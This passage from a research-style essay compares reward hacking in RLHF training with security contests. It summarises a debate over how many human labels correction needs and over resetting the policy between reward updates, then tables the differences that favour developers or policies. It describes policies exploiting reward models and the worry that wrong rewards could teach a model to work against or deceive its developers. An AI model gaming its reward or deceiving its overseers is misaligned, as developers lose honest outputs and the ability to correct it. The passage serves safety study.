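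A FAR AI researcher largely accepted this for ordinary training with human feedback. He thought the policy would, at worst, go from one exploit to the next without ever becoming useful, which would probably not be dangerous. But he expected the number of labels needed to be a serious problem.

The number of labels a reward model needs depends on how well it generalises from each correction. Suppose an answer can have any combination of 20 misleading features. If the reward model learns to discount each feature separately, 20 well-chosen corrections might be enough, but if it has to learn every combination, it needs more than a million. Training other models explicitly on attacks had made them more robust but still left them vulnerable, and the FAR AI researcher saw no reason why human feedback would do better.

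He also doubted that developers could collect labels quickly enough when training teaches a model new abilities, because this would take many more steps than bringing out abilities it already has. The argument fails when a task is too complex for people to judge, since they can't correct mistakes they don't see.

They also disagreed about lasting effects. The FAR AI researcher worried that one period of wrong rewards might create a part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might either remove that part or teach it to deceive the developers better. The critic doubted that occasional training on exploits would much affect the model's behavior elsewhere. The experiments described here can't settle this, because they measured hacking and output quality, not whether a model had acquired aims of its own.

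The FAR AI researcher suggested a more careful procedure. The developer would train a policy against the current reward model, have people judge its outputs, and update the reward model. The developer would then restore the policy to its last checkpoint, a copy saved before that round of training, and train it again with the new reward. This could be repeated until people approved of the result, so the final policy would have had little or no training on the wrong reward. He expected this to need far more labels, and thought the number of extra labels would be a good measure of how much the reward model's weaknesses matter.

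Wolf and colleagues' later experiments partly support the critic, since fresh preferences reduced overoptimisation. But the reduction was reliable only when the policy restarted each round, which is closer to the FAR AI researcher's procedure. The labels also came from a gold reward model that, by definition, the policy could not exploit.

The failure of Baldo and colleagues' repaired reward model is weak evidence against the critic. The critic assumed human judges whom the policy hadn't fooled, but Baldo and colleagues' labels didn't come from people. A fair test would use human raters, vary the number of steps between updates and check some of the raters' judgements against later outcomes.

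### Which differences matter for the comparison

A difference weakens the comparison if it gives developers a defence that security teams lacked, because a method that failed in security might then work in AI training. A difference strengthens the comparison if it makes a policy at least as hard to keep up with as an attacker, because the failures seen in security are then likely to recur.

| Difference | Whom it favours | Effect on the comparison |
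|---|---|---|
| The developer logs every output | Developer | Weakens it for hacks that someone can recognise |
| The developer can pause training or reset the policy | Developer | Weakens it, if the developer also corrects the reward |
| Small runs can predict when hacking will take over | Developer | Weakens it for known loopholes |
| The policy may have no motive outside the reward | Developer | Weakens it early in training; untested for models that might have acquired other aims |
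| The policy gets a score for every attempt | Policy | Strengthens it |
| The policy pays no money for failures | Policy | Strengthens it, though low scores and effort still discourage some hacks |
| Raters may never learn that an answer fooled them | Policy | Strengthens it where only judgement supports the reward |
| The developer can penalise distance from the starting model | Developer | Untested: a small penalty failed, and a larger one might also hold back honest learning |
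| The policy follows a graded score | Policy, in theory | Untested for gradual hacks; no significant difference in one coding environment |
| Each human update permits a little more optimisation | Developer, if raters aren't fooled | Untested with real raters |
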